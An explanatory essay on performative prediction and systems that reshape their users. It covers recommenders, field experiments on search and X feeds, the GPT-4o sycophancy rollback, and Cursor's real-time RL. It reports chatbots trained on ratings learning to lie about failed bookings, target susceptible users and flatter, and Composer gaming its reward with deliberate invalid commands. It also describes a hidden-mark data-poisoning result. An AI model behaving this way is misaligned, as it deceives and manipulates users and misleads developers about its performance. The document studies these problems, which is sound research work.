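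Hardt and colleagues reach stronger conclusions for people who deliberately adapt to a platform, such as video makers who change their videos to get a better ranking. These people won't adapt so much that the best alternative would be better for them. A good alternative therefore limits the platform's power, and in a simple model with two interchangeable firms, each firm's power falls to zero at equilibrium. Personalised decisions increase a firm's power because it can then push each person as far as they are willing to go.

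This protection depends on people noticing what they lose by adapting. A viewer whose tastes have gradually changed may see no reason to leave. Systems that compete for the same audience can also gain by influencing it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misaligned behaviour that emerges when language models compete for audiences.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Chatbots can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down much as recommenders learn from clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that repeatedly trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held conversations, a second language model rated them as a user might, and training made highly rated replies more likely. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct,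 which had already undergone safety training, and used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking with a faulty tool | No mention of the fault | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
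| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the rating came after the chatbot had influenced the user, so even a short planning horizon included the benefit of that influence.

In these experiments all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating the rest appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible. The average user would have noticed nothing wrong, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

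Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, it led the chatbot to stop lying about success and instead talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

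Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding results up to ten steps ahead, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment does not show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. A more serious limitation is that the study did not use real users. They argue that deploying such chatbots to people would be costly and possibly unethical, and that the result matters as long as some small minority gives ratings of this kind.

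Research from 2026 gives reasons both to doubt results from simulated users and to take them seriously. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic, less natural and more alike than real people, and reacted differently over several turns, so a chatbot may face different incentives in simulation and in use. But the paper also found that training on preferences amplifies whatever predicts approval and crowds out other qualities, and it cites new evidence that flattering chatbots make people behave less helpfully towards others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which bias in preference data leads to bias in the learned reward, and then in the model's behaviour.

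A model may become misaligned even when ratings reward nothing harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models that keep learning from their own outputs. In one experiment, a model learns from the feedback of friendly simulated users, who praise features such as clarity and accept refusals without complaint.

### Three ways to raise the same score

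Changing people's tastes is only one way for a system to raise its score. It can also lose the users it serves badly, or get them to give ratings that do not reflect their experience. Suppose that the two-genre platform has 100 users and shows only B:

| What happens | Users | Users who like what they see | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| The platform switches to A and tastes change | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
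| Half of the dissatisfied users leave | 85 | 70 | 0.82 |
| The platform misleads half of the dissatisfied users into giving a like | 100 | 70 | 0.85 |

All three changes raise the average, but only the change in tastes leads more people to like what they see. A platform that counted total likes would gain nothing from the departures, but it would still gain from the false ratings. Following the original 100 users would reveal the departures. The platform would need evidence it cannot influence, such as whether a booking exists, to discover the false ratings.

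The experiments above include all three. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, the recommender changes both users' interests and which users stay. The lying booking assistant corrupts ratings, since the user still wants the ticket but wrongly believes that it exists. In the therapy setting where 2% of users are susceptible, the chatbot singles out people whose ratings already reward harm, while nobody's tastes change and nobody leaves. Users can also select themselves, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) considers what happens when people with different politics choose different models and each model learns from its own users.

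### Are users too hard to move?

If users barely respond to recommendations, trying to change their tastes may not increase the platform's reward. Suppose the two-genre platform can influence a share $\delta$ of its users, so that $p=0.3+\delta x$. Showing only B earns 0.7, while showing only A earns $0.3+\delta$, which is higher only if $\delta$ is above 0.4. Even a platform that can influence 35% of its users therefore does best by showing B.

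The gain may also be hard to find. Even with $\delta=0.6$, showing a little more of A lowers the score once tastes have adjusted. The score is 0.49 when A makes up about 42% of recommendations, and it does not return to 0.7 until A makes up more than 83%. A learner that makes small changes and keeps only those that raise the score will therefore stay with B.

Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose opinion moves part of the way towards what a platform recommends. If the person gradually uses the platform less, the opinion drifts back to where it began. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. Both models assume that people notice the influence and want to resist it.

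The objection is strongest for a system that treats everyone the same, because it must displease many people to change some of them. A chatbot that adapts to each person can influence one susceptible user without displeasing the others, so it can gain no matter how firmly the others hold to their tastes, as the experiment with 2% of users illustrates. The objection also doesn't apply when a system gains by losing dissatisfied users or corrupting their ratings, since neither requires anyone's tastes to change.

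## Do people respond in the way the guarantees assume?

The convergence guarantees for repeated retraining assume that people's response changes continuously with the policy, and only by a small amount per unit of policy change. The basic model also assumes that the same policy always produces the same response, whatever policies came before it. Researchers have measured responses in schools, credit markets, search engines and social media, but seldom to check these assumptions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and concluded that practitioners lack a straightforward way to assess how serious performativity is in a given case.

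### Jumps at a cutoff

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time. It labelled students high-risk if this estimate, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. About 11% of students received this label, and the department recommended that schools attend to them first.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Students just above and just below it should be almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at that point measures the label's effect. They fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side, using only students within 0.01 of the cutoff, and measured the gap between the lines.

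| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Both intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin data as showing a discontinuous jump, a stronger claim than these estimates support. An earlier randomised trial of such warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

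Even if the jump is real, the population as a whole may respond smoothly. Moving the cutoff by 0.001 would change the label of about 94 students in the Wisconsin sample, and an effect of 4.8 percentage points would produce four or five more graduates. A small policy change affects few people if their scores are well spread out. The response is abrupt only if many people cross a cutoff together, as when every driver sees the same traffic forecast.

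The label also didn't correspond to any fixed treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no set guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. A prediction could also affect the training data only after about five years. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, because later students had not yet reached graduation.

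### People who aim for the cutoff

Abrupt responses can also come from people who change their own data to get a better decision. Suppose a lender accepts credit scores of 620 or more, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 30 points to get a loan. If they know the rule and can control their scores exactly, everyone between 590 and 620 moves to 620 and nobody else moves. The distribution of scores then has a spike at the cutoff and an empty stretch below it.

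Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that perfectly rational applicants always produce discontinuities of this kind if they respond at all. They also show that, in a model with a single score, a stable cutoff exists if every applicant games the rule perfectly, but not if a randomly chosen share of applicants, however small, never reacts.

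When some applicants don't respond to the cutoff, the otherwise empty stretch just below it contains only people who haven't changed their scores. If the cutoff is high, many of these people are good risks, so retraining on the lender's data lowers it. At a lower cutoff, applicants who are likely to default gather exactly at the cutoff, so retraining raises it again, and the cycle repeats.

Real scores seldom look like this. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect four cases from earlier research:

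- In credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, the distribution appears continuous.
- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews. The ratings show no significant jump at the rounding thresholds.
- Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers raised the marks of students who had just missed them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading.
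- In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Those who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction.

The teachers knew the rule and could set the score exactly. Most people lack at least one of these advantages, so their responses are more likely to be smooth, as the theorems require. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which each person aims at the cutoff plus a random error. The errors smooth out the spike, so a cutoff that is at least locally stable exists even if some people never react.

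Random error in applicants' estimates of the cutoff supports the assumption that their response is continuous, but the response can still be steep. If applicants misjudge the cutoff by only a point or two, nearly all of those who adjust will end up close to 620, and moving the cutoff slightly will move them all.

Assuming the wrong model of behaviour also affects the search for an optimal policy. Under mild conditions, a lender who assumes applicants will game the rule perfectly chooses a cutoff at least as strict as it would if it assumed any other response in a broad class. Applicants who would have repaid must then make the most effort to be accepted.

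### Clicks on search results

The size of a response is easiest to measure when it appears immediately. For *An Engine Not a Camera: Measuring Performative Power of Online Search*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement of the search results for each new query. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it during their ordinary searches, almost all on Google. After exclusions, including each person's first four days of data, 45,625 clicks remained.

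Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. A drop of one place, combined with adverts and shopping boxes on the page, removed 66% of the clicks that the top result would otherwise have received.

In every arrangement, the result placed first received the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to stable among the simple rearrangements the researchers tried, and a search engine that learned only from these clicks could keep an inferior ranking. The data still contained signs that Google's original order was better, because its top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

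Position effects are not always so large in absolute terms. In the study of search adverts that Hardt and colleagues use as an example, the top slot raised the click rate by 0.48 percentage points compared with the second slot, a 21% increase over a rate of about 2.3%.

These are responses to the platform's current action. In a Markov decision process, the ranking is the action and the click determines the reward, so an ordinary model can already include the effect of position. The sensitivity $\epsilon_r$ instead measures whether the same person in the same situation responds differently to the same ranking because the overall policy has changed. The search experiment cannot measure this because its analysis assumes that the arrangement shown for one query doesn't affect behaviour on later queries.

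### Changes in political attitudes

Experiments on social media keep each person on the same kind of feed for days or weeks, and measure opinions as well as behaviour. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some users had to switch feeds, while others stayed on the one they already used.

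Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested a narrower change with 1,256 users of X. Their browser extension altered how often people saw posts expressing hostility to political opponents or undemocratic attitudes. It left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week it moved such posts down one group's feeds and added them to another's. Each group had its own control group.

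| Change to the feed | Engagement | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm switched on (X) | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Algorithm switched off (X) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 91% fewer hostile posts (X) | No significant change | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
| 23% more hostile posts (X) | No significant change | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party |
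| Algorithm switched off (Facebook and Instagram) | Down | No detectable change |

Degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither change to X's algorithm had a significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties. The last row uses Gauthier and colleagues' summary of a large study during the 2020 American election. They also report that research on YouTube's algorithm found little evidence that it confines people to like-minded content.

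Engagement and attitudes can therefore change separately. Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram changed how much people used the platforms, without a detectable effect on their views. When Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts people saw, their feelings about other people changed but their engagement hardly did. A platform that measured only engagement could conclude from that experiment that its users hardly respond, and retrain as if its environment were fixed.

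Perceptions may also lag behind behaviour. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) imposed algorithmic and chronological timelines on Twitter users for a week. It found that this affected users' behaviour more than their perceptions, including their attitudes to the news they saw. But a week may be too short for such attitudes to change.

The experiment with hostile posts comes closest to testing different amounts of exposure, but it does not show a proportional response. Feelings changed by about 0.02 degrees for each 1% cut in hostile posts and about 0.11 degrees for each 1% increase, more than four times as much. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics, whereas the removed posts were whatever the user would otherwise have seen. The uncertainty intervals are also wide enough that the effect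 per 1% could be the same in both directions.

### The same policy with different results

The experiment on X found that a feed's effect may depend on what people used before it:

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 11.7% |
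| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised both figures, but switching it off had no significant effect on either. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may also explain why experiments that only switch an algorithm off find no political effect.

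This pattern fits a ratchet better, where people readily follow a new account and seldom remove it. Gradual forgetting would not produce it. Suppose opinions move a fixed share of the remaining distance towards the current feed's long-run level, as in the earlier example of listeners who slowly tire of jazz. Seven weeks with the algorithm on and seven weeks with it off would then have equal and opposite effects on similar users who had fully adjusted to their earlier feeds. On the Trump question, the estimates were 5.5 points and 1.0 point. The earlier theorems for populations with memory require the influence of the past to fade, so they would not cover a permanent ratchet either.

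There are two reasons for caution. Users had chosen their original feeds, so the minority who began with the chronological feed may simply be easier to influence. For the Trump question alone, the two effects differ by about 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 10 (calculated from the published figures), so the difference could be due to chance.

The response to a policy can also change from month to month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates, from a model rather than an experiment, that a chronological feed would have lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months. If the estimate is right, anyone using Hardt's method to measure feedback from two rounds of retraining could mistake a month-to-month change for a response to the platform.

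### Users who train their recommender

People also respond to what they believe a platform will do with their data. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 participants in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences between groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

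Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. A control group, which heard nothing about how the system learned, fell in between.

Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the general public's taste. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system what they liked.

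In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they use such tactics on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so the platform won't show them too many similar ones. Others keep separate accounts for different moods or browse in private mode.

This is closer to what $\epsilon_r$ describes than the search experiment is, because people responded differently to songs from the same random selection. But the basic model can't represent the cause, because its environment map depends only on the deployed policy, which was the same for everyone here. A music service could change its own data by announcing a new way of learning from likes, before changing any recommendations.

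It also means that getting more likes does not necessarily mean people enjoy the content more. Cen and colleagues measured behaviour over only a few minutes, so they could not tell whether these tactics last or whether recommendations change people's tastes.

The chatbot experiments in the previous section don't answer this question either, because Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people. To test the assumption for chatbots, researchers would need to give real people assistants that flatter them to different degrees, and later ask all of them to rate the same answers.

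### Why these results do not give the sensitivities

The limits $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ must hold for every pair of policies. An experiment that compares two policies gives only a lower bound on the sensitivity, because another pair might produce a larger response.

Even this lower limit depends on the distance between the policies, which outside researchers usually cannot calculate. Suppose an experiment with a single state finds that a reward changes by 0.05. If the policies always choose different actions, their distance is $\sqrt2$ and the sensitivity is at least 0.035. If they differ in only a tenth of their choices, the distance is about 0.14 and the sensitivity is at least 0.35, ten times as high.

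The experiments also measured average changes in clicks or opinions, which combine different situations. The theorems require rewards and transition probabilities for each state and action. None of the experiments measured how a new policy changed the probability of moving from one listening history or state of mind to the next.

Experiments on individuals can also miss responses that spread between people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that inferring a platform's power from such measurements assumes that one user's behaviour does not affect another's. If a few thousand people get a new feed, their friends still post and share under the old one. Deploying the feed to everyone could have a larger or smaller effect than the experiment measured.

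A study that finds no effect does not establish an upper limit on how strongly people respond. In the earlier ten-state example, sensitivities of just 0.001 required an enormous penalty. Suppose researchers want to detect a change of 0.001 between two policies that are one unit apart, and record one reward of 0 or 1 from each person. If both rewards are equally likely, they would need about two million people per policy to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to half that change. A study with several thousand participants can detect politically important effects, but it cannot show that a response is small enough for the theorem to apply.

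### An experiment that could measure them

A platform could learn much more by testing a series of policies between its current policy $\pi_0$ and an alternative $\pi_1$:

$$\pi_x=(1-x)\,\pi_0+x\,\pi_1.$$

In every state, $\pi_x$ blends the action probabilities, so its distance from the current policy is exactly $x\|\pi_1-\pi_0\|$. The experiment would then work as follows:

1. Assign values of $x$, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, at random to whole towns or groups of friends, so that people who influence each other receive the same policy.
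2. Reserve a small, equal share of recommendations in every group for randomly chosen items. These show how people in the same state respond to the same item under different policies, and what state they move to next.
3. Measure the responses repeatedly until they stop changing, and survey people about tastes and opinions that the reward doesn't include.
4. Return some groups to $\pi_0$ and keep measuring, to see whether the effects fade.
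5. Repeat the experiment at another time of year, and vary what people learn about how the system uses their data.

Suppose that $\pi_0$ plays only pop and $\pi_1$ only jazz, and that the share of people who like the randomly chosen jazz tracks is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Value of $x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 50% | 51% | 52% | 53% | 54% |
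| After six months | 50% | 52% | 54% | 65% | 67% |

With a single state, neighbouring policies are about 0.14 apart. After one month, each step changes the reward for jazz by 0.01, so the sensitivity is at least 0.07. After six months, the step from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the reward by 0.11, so the sensitivity is at least about 0.78. A one-month test would have been too short to show this, and a test of only two widely spaced policies would have missed the steep part. The platform should next test values between 0.2 and 0.3. If the reward still changes by the same amount over smaller and smaller steps, the response is probably a jump, and no finite sensitivity describes it.

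This could justify an upper limit for policies near the current one, if the platform assumes that nothing more abrupt happens between the values it tested, but it would not prove a limit for every policy. Small steps also make an experiment easier to sustain. In the European Commission's case against Google, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users reacted badly to the lower quality of the results.

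### Guarantees that survive

If an assumption fails, some weaker results from the earlier sections still hold:

| What people do | What the learner can lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Respond abruptly | A single stable model or policy may not exist | Nearly stable mixtures for prediction with convex losses; local stability for policies |
| Respond strongly but continuously | Retraining may not converge | A stable solution exists under the earlier conditions, but finding it can be very hard |
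| Respond differently over time | There is no fixed stable point | Retraining can follow a slowly moving one if the response is weak enough |
| Remember earlier policies | The basic convergence condition may be too weak | Stricter conditions suffice if the memory fades; mixtures for prediction need no such condition |

The results on mixtures are the most robust and would hold even for a ratchet like the one on X. Farina and Perdomo also show that, for squared error, if a learner retrains on all its past data, its distance from stability after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

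But the guarantee covers a rival's performance only on data that the deployed models produced. If people remember earlier models, they could have responded differently had the rival been deployed from the start, or had the same models been deployed in another order. The result also does not extend to policies in general, because changing transitions can make global stability impossible even for mixtures.

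An optimal policy is harder to find under the same conditions. Following the gradient requires people's responses to change smoothly as the policy changes. Testing variations one after another also requires people to respond to each as if they had not experienced the previous one. Evidence from X suggests that they may not, since users kept following accounts that its algorithm had shown them.

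## What should designers of systems that reshape their users aim for?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and it later published two accounts of what had gone wrong. A designer can test each possible aim by asking whether it would have prevented the flattery.

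### A flattering update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for example for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

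The update did well in standard tests before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that one version won the A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

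The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

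### Had the users changed?

Part of this sequence fits the performative model. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, so many of the people whose ratings trained the April version had probably spent months using earlier ones. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that the company's leaders received emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI also noticed that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. If ChatGPT's behaviour encouraged this, deployment had changed both what users asked ChatGPT and which responses they rewarded.

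But people may prefer an agreeable answer in their first conversation, so ordinary reinforcement learning can produce flattery even in a fixed environment, where users never change. The flattering version was also live for only a few days, too short for its effects on users to feed into another major update, and OpenAI published no evidence that users' tastes had shifted. The flaw in the reward is well documented. It is plausible that performativity also contributed, but its effect has not been measured.

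OpenAI's first remedy was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret the flattery, but it can also reward influence that raises satisfaction only later, as the earlier result on planning horizons showed. Return visits are already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and they were reportedly higher for the sycophantic version.

### Aiming for the highest score

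Papers on algorithms for finding optimal policies, such as Chen and Huang's, treat the highest performative value as the real goal. This makes most sense when the system's purpose is to change people, as with apps that help them stop smoking or drive more safely. Suppose a driving app's reward is a reduction in crashes. A policy that teaches people to brake earlier should get credit for the change in their driving, but retraining could overlook it because retraining evaluates each policy on drivers' current habits.

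The designer needs to know how people would respond to untried policies, and needs a reward that still means the same thing after they respond. A crash is as bad after the coaching as before it, but a thumbs-up is less dependable because a user who has grown used to praise may give one for praise alone. If ratings were ChatGPT's only reward, the optimal policy would flatter people whenever that raised ratings, whether they had always liked flattery or learned to like it.

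### Aiming for stability

A stable policy is an easier goal for the designer, who can test it using data from the current environment. It also ends the cycle in which each retrained model changes the population and so goes out of date.

Stability can also make forecasts calibrated. If the loss is squared error and the model is flexible enough to fit the average outcome for every type of person, a stable model's forecast for each type equals that average. For example, 70% of the patients given a 70% risk then have the outcome. A doctor choosing a treatment may need calibration more than the lowest possible loss, which a model can sometimes reach with exaggerated forecasts, as in the earlier coin example.

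Stability doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will be truthful. Users who have come to expect praise would rate a frank assistant poorly, so retraining on their ratings would preserve the praise. OpenAI restored its earlier model because it gave weight to evidence other than the ratings, which the definition of stability doesn't take into account.

### Limiting the shift

A designer who distrusts the score can limit how far the system moves people. Carroll and colleagues, whose simulated recommender learned to shift its users' tastes, propose that designers list some "safe shifts", changes in taste that they trust not to be particularly problematic. These shifts define a trust region, and the system is penalized for leading users outside it.

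Their reference points are the two from the earlier simulation: users' initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations, which stand in for natural development. The training objective adds up three scores for the same recommendations, with equal weight:

| Engagement, judged by | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty | Short horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
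| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Their initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Their tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |

For the long-horizon recommender, the penalty reduced engagement, as a platform would normally measure it, by 30%, but greatly improved the other two scores. It did not reduce engagement for the short-horizon recommender, which scored only 5.71 without the penalty. The method also worked when the researchers trained the long-horizon recommender entirely on simulated users learned from old logs. That recommender then scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 with the original users.

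The penalty worked as intended in the simulation, but these results don't show that the aim is right, because the researchers judged success by the same three scores they used for training. The designer must also estimate tastes that nobody can observe, including those users would have had in different circumstances. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty can discourage harmless changes.

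The random baseline is hard to apply to a chatbot, since random replies are not a natural state of affairs. People without access to the chatbot would be a better reference group. But if those people already preferred flattering answers, the penalty would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery.

### Keeping tastes where they are

Dean and Morgenstern consider the stricter aim of leaving each person's taste unchanged. Their earlier rule for how tastes respond to recommendations treats a taste $p_t$ and an item $q_t$ as directions. The next taste points along

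$$p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t\cdot q_t)\,q_t,$$

where $p_t\cdot q_t$ is the match between them and $\eta_t$, the strength of the effect, can now vary over time. Getting a good match is almost trivial, because repeating any item that the user likes slightly is enough. If there are fewer items than users, people near the same item lose the differences between them, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

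Always recommending the closest item does not keep a taste still, because the taste drifts towards that item. They instead choose items at random, with probabilities $\alpha_i$ that make the pulls cancel out. The probabilities determine a matrix,

$$\Sigma=\sum_i\alpha_i\,q_iq_i^{\top},$$

and over time the taste settles along the direction that $\Sigma$ stretches most (its dominant eigenvector). The designer therefore picks probabilities for which this direction is the user's initial taste.

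For example, suppose a user's taste points at 0° and the recommender shows items at 30° and −30° equally often. The matrix has the value 0.75 along the user's taste and 0.25 at right angles to it, so the taste stays near 0° and every recommendation has a match of about 0.87. If the only items are at 60° and −60°, the two values swap, and showing both items equally often eventually turns the taste by 90°. The method therefore requires items reasonably close to what the user already likes.

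Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with suitable items, the total departure from the initial taste probably grows only logarithmically with time. The proof assumes that people become less impressionable as they see more items. If they don't, their taste keeps fluctuating. The method also requires the initial taste. The recommender can sometimes estimate this from people's reactions, but each item it shows for that purpose also changes their taste. If people grow bored instead of attached, the calculated mixture will be wrong.

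A system that achieved this aim would also prevent people from acquiring tastes they might be glad to have. It would not have solved OpenAI's problem either, because a mixture of praise and criticism might keep someone's appetite for praise at its original level without making the praise more truthful.

### Asking which changes people want

Some changes in taste are welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Carroll and colleagues' penalty could discourage a recipe site from helping with such a change. Ashton and Franklin argue that the system must instead learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to like a guilty pleasure.

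One proposal is for a recommender to warn people how an item might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show people the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference. People may also care how a change comes about. They might accept a new taste that came from learning but reject the same taste if it came from manipulation.

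This aim comes closest to the problem with GPT-4o. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, but not whether they want an assistant that gives such answers. If OpenAI had asked people in advance whether ChatGPT should tell them when they were wrong, their replies might have contradicted their ratings. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose from several default personalities. This lets users express some of these wishes, but doesn't tell them how each personality might affect them.

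The approach depends on predicting how an item will change a particular person, which is difficult. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then obtain their consent. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

Asking people afterwards can also miss harmful changes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that some users immediately regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, but most who adopted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed kept believing them. People who still hold such beliefs would probably approve of the change, so it matters that designers ask before it happens.

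### Limiting the provider's power

Another option is to limit how many people one provider can change, and by how much. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend measuring a provider's performative power. An experiment with any one of the provider's possible actions gives a lower bound on that power.

They illustrate this with a shopping site that gets 80% of its traffic from Google referrals. Suppose 70% of those referrals come while Google ranks the site first or second, and that moving the site down and surrounding it with other content would remove about 53% of the clicks it gets in those positions (0.8 × 0.66). Google could then control at least $0.8\times0.7\times0.53$, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Regulators could use such figures to judge whether a remedy has reduced the provider's power.

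ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update. A new default personality that changed the behaviour of 1% of them would affect 5 million people. Spreading users across several providers would reduce the reach of any one mistake, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce flattery, because providers might compete by offering more of it. Limiting power also restricts beneficial influence.

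Users can gain some power of their own by coordinating the data they supply. In a result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a share $\alpha$ of users attach a hidden mark to their data, together with the label they want the platform to assign to it. If the mark's natural frequency is $\xi$ and the platform fits its data perfectly, they succeed with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

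If 1% of users add a mark to their data that otherwise appears once in 100,000 examples, they can in theory make the trained model give marked examples the label they chose at least 99.9% of the time. Musicians or gig workers could use this influence to improve their position. A small group with worse intentions could use it too, so a company that trains on user data has to guard against some coordinated feedback.

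### What developers disclosed in 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, now retrains much faster than OpenAI did in 2025. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

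Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores, neither of which required any change in users. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the reward in both cases.

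Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This assumes that the model doesn't change what users want or how they work. Edits might also survive longer because programmers get used to the tool and check its work less carefully. With a release every five hours, a programmer could encounter 144 versions in a month, which would make it hard to trace a gradual change in habits to any one version. Programmers can at least run the code, a test that flattery cannot influence.

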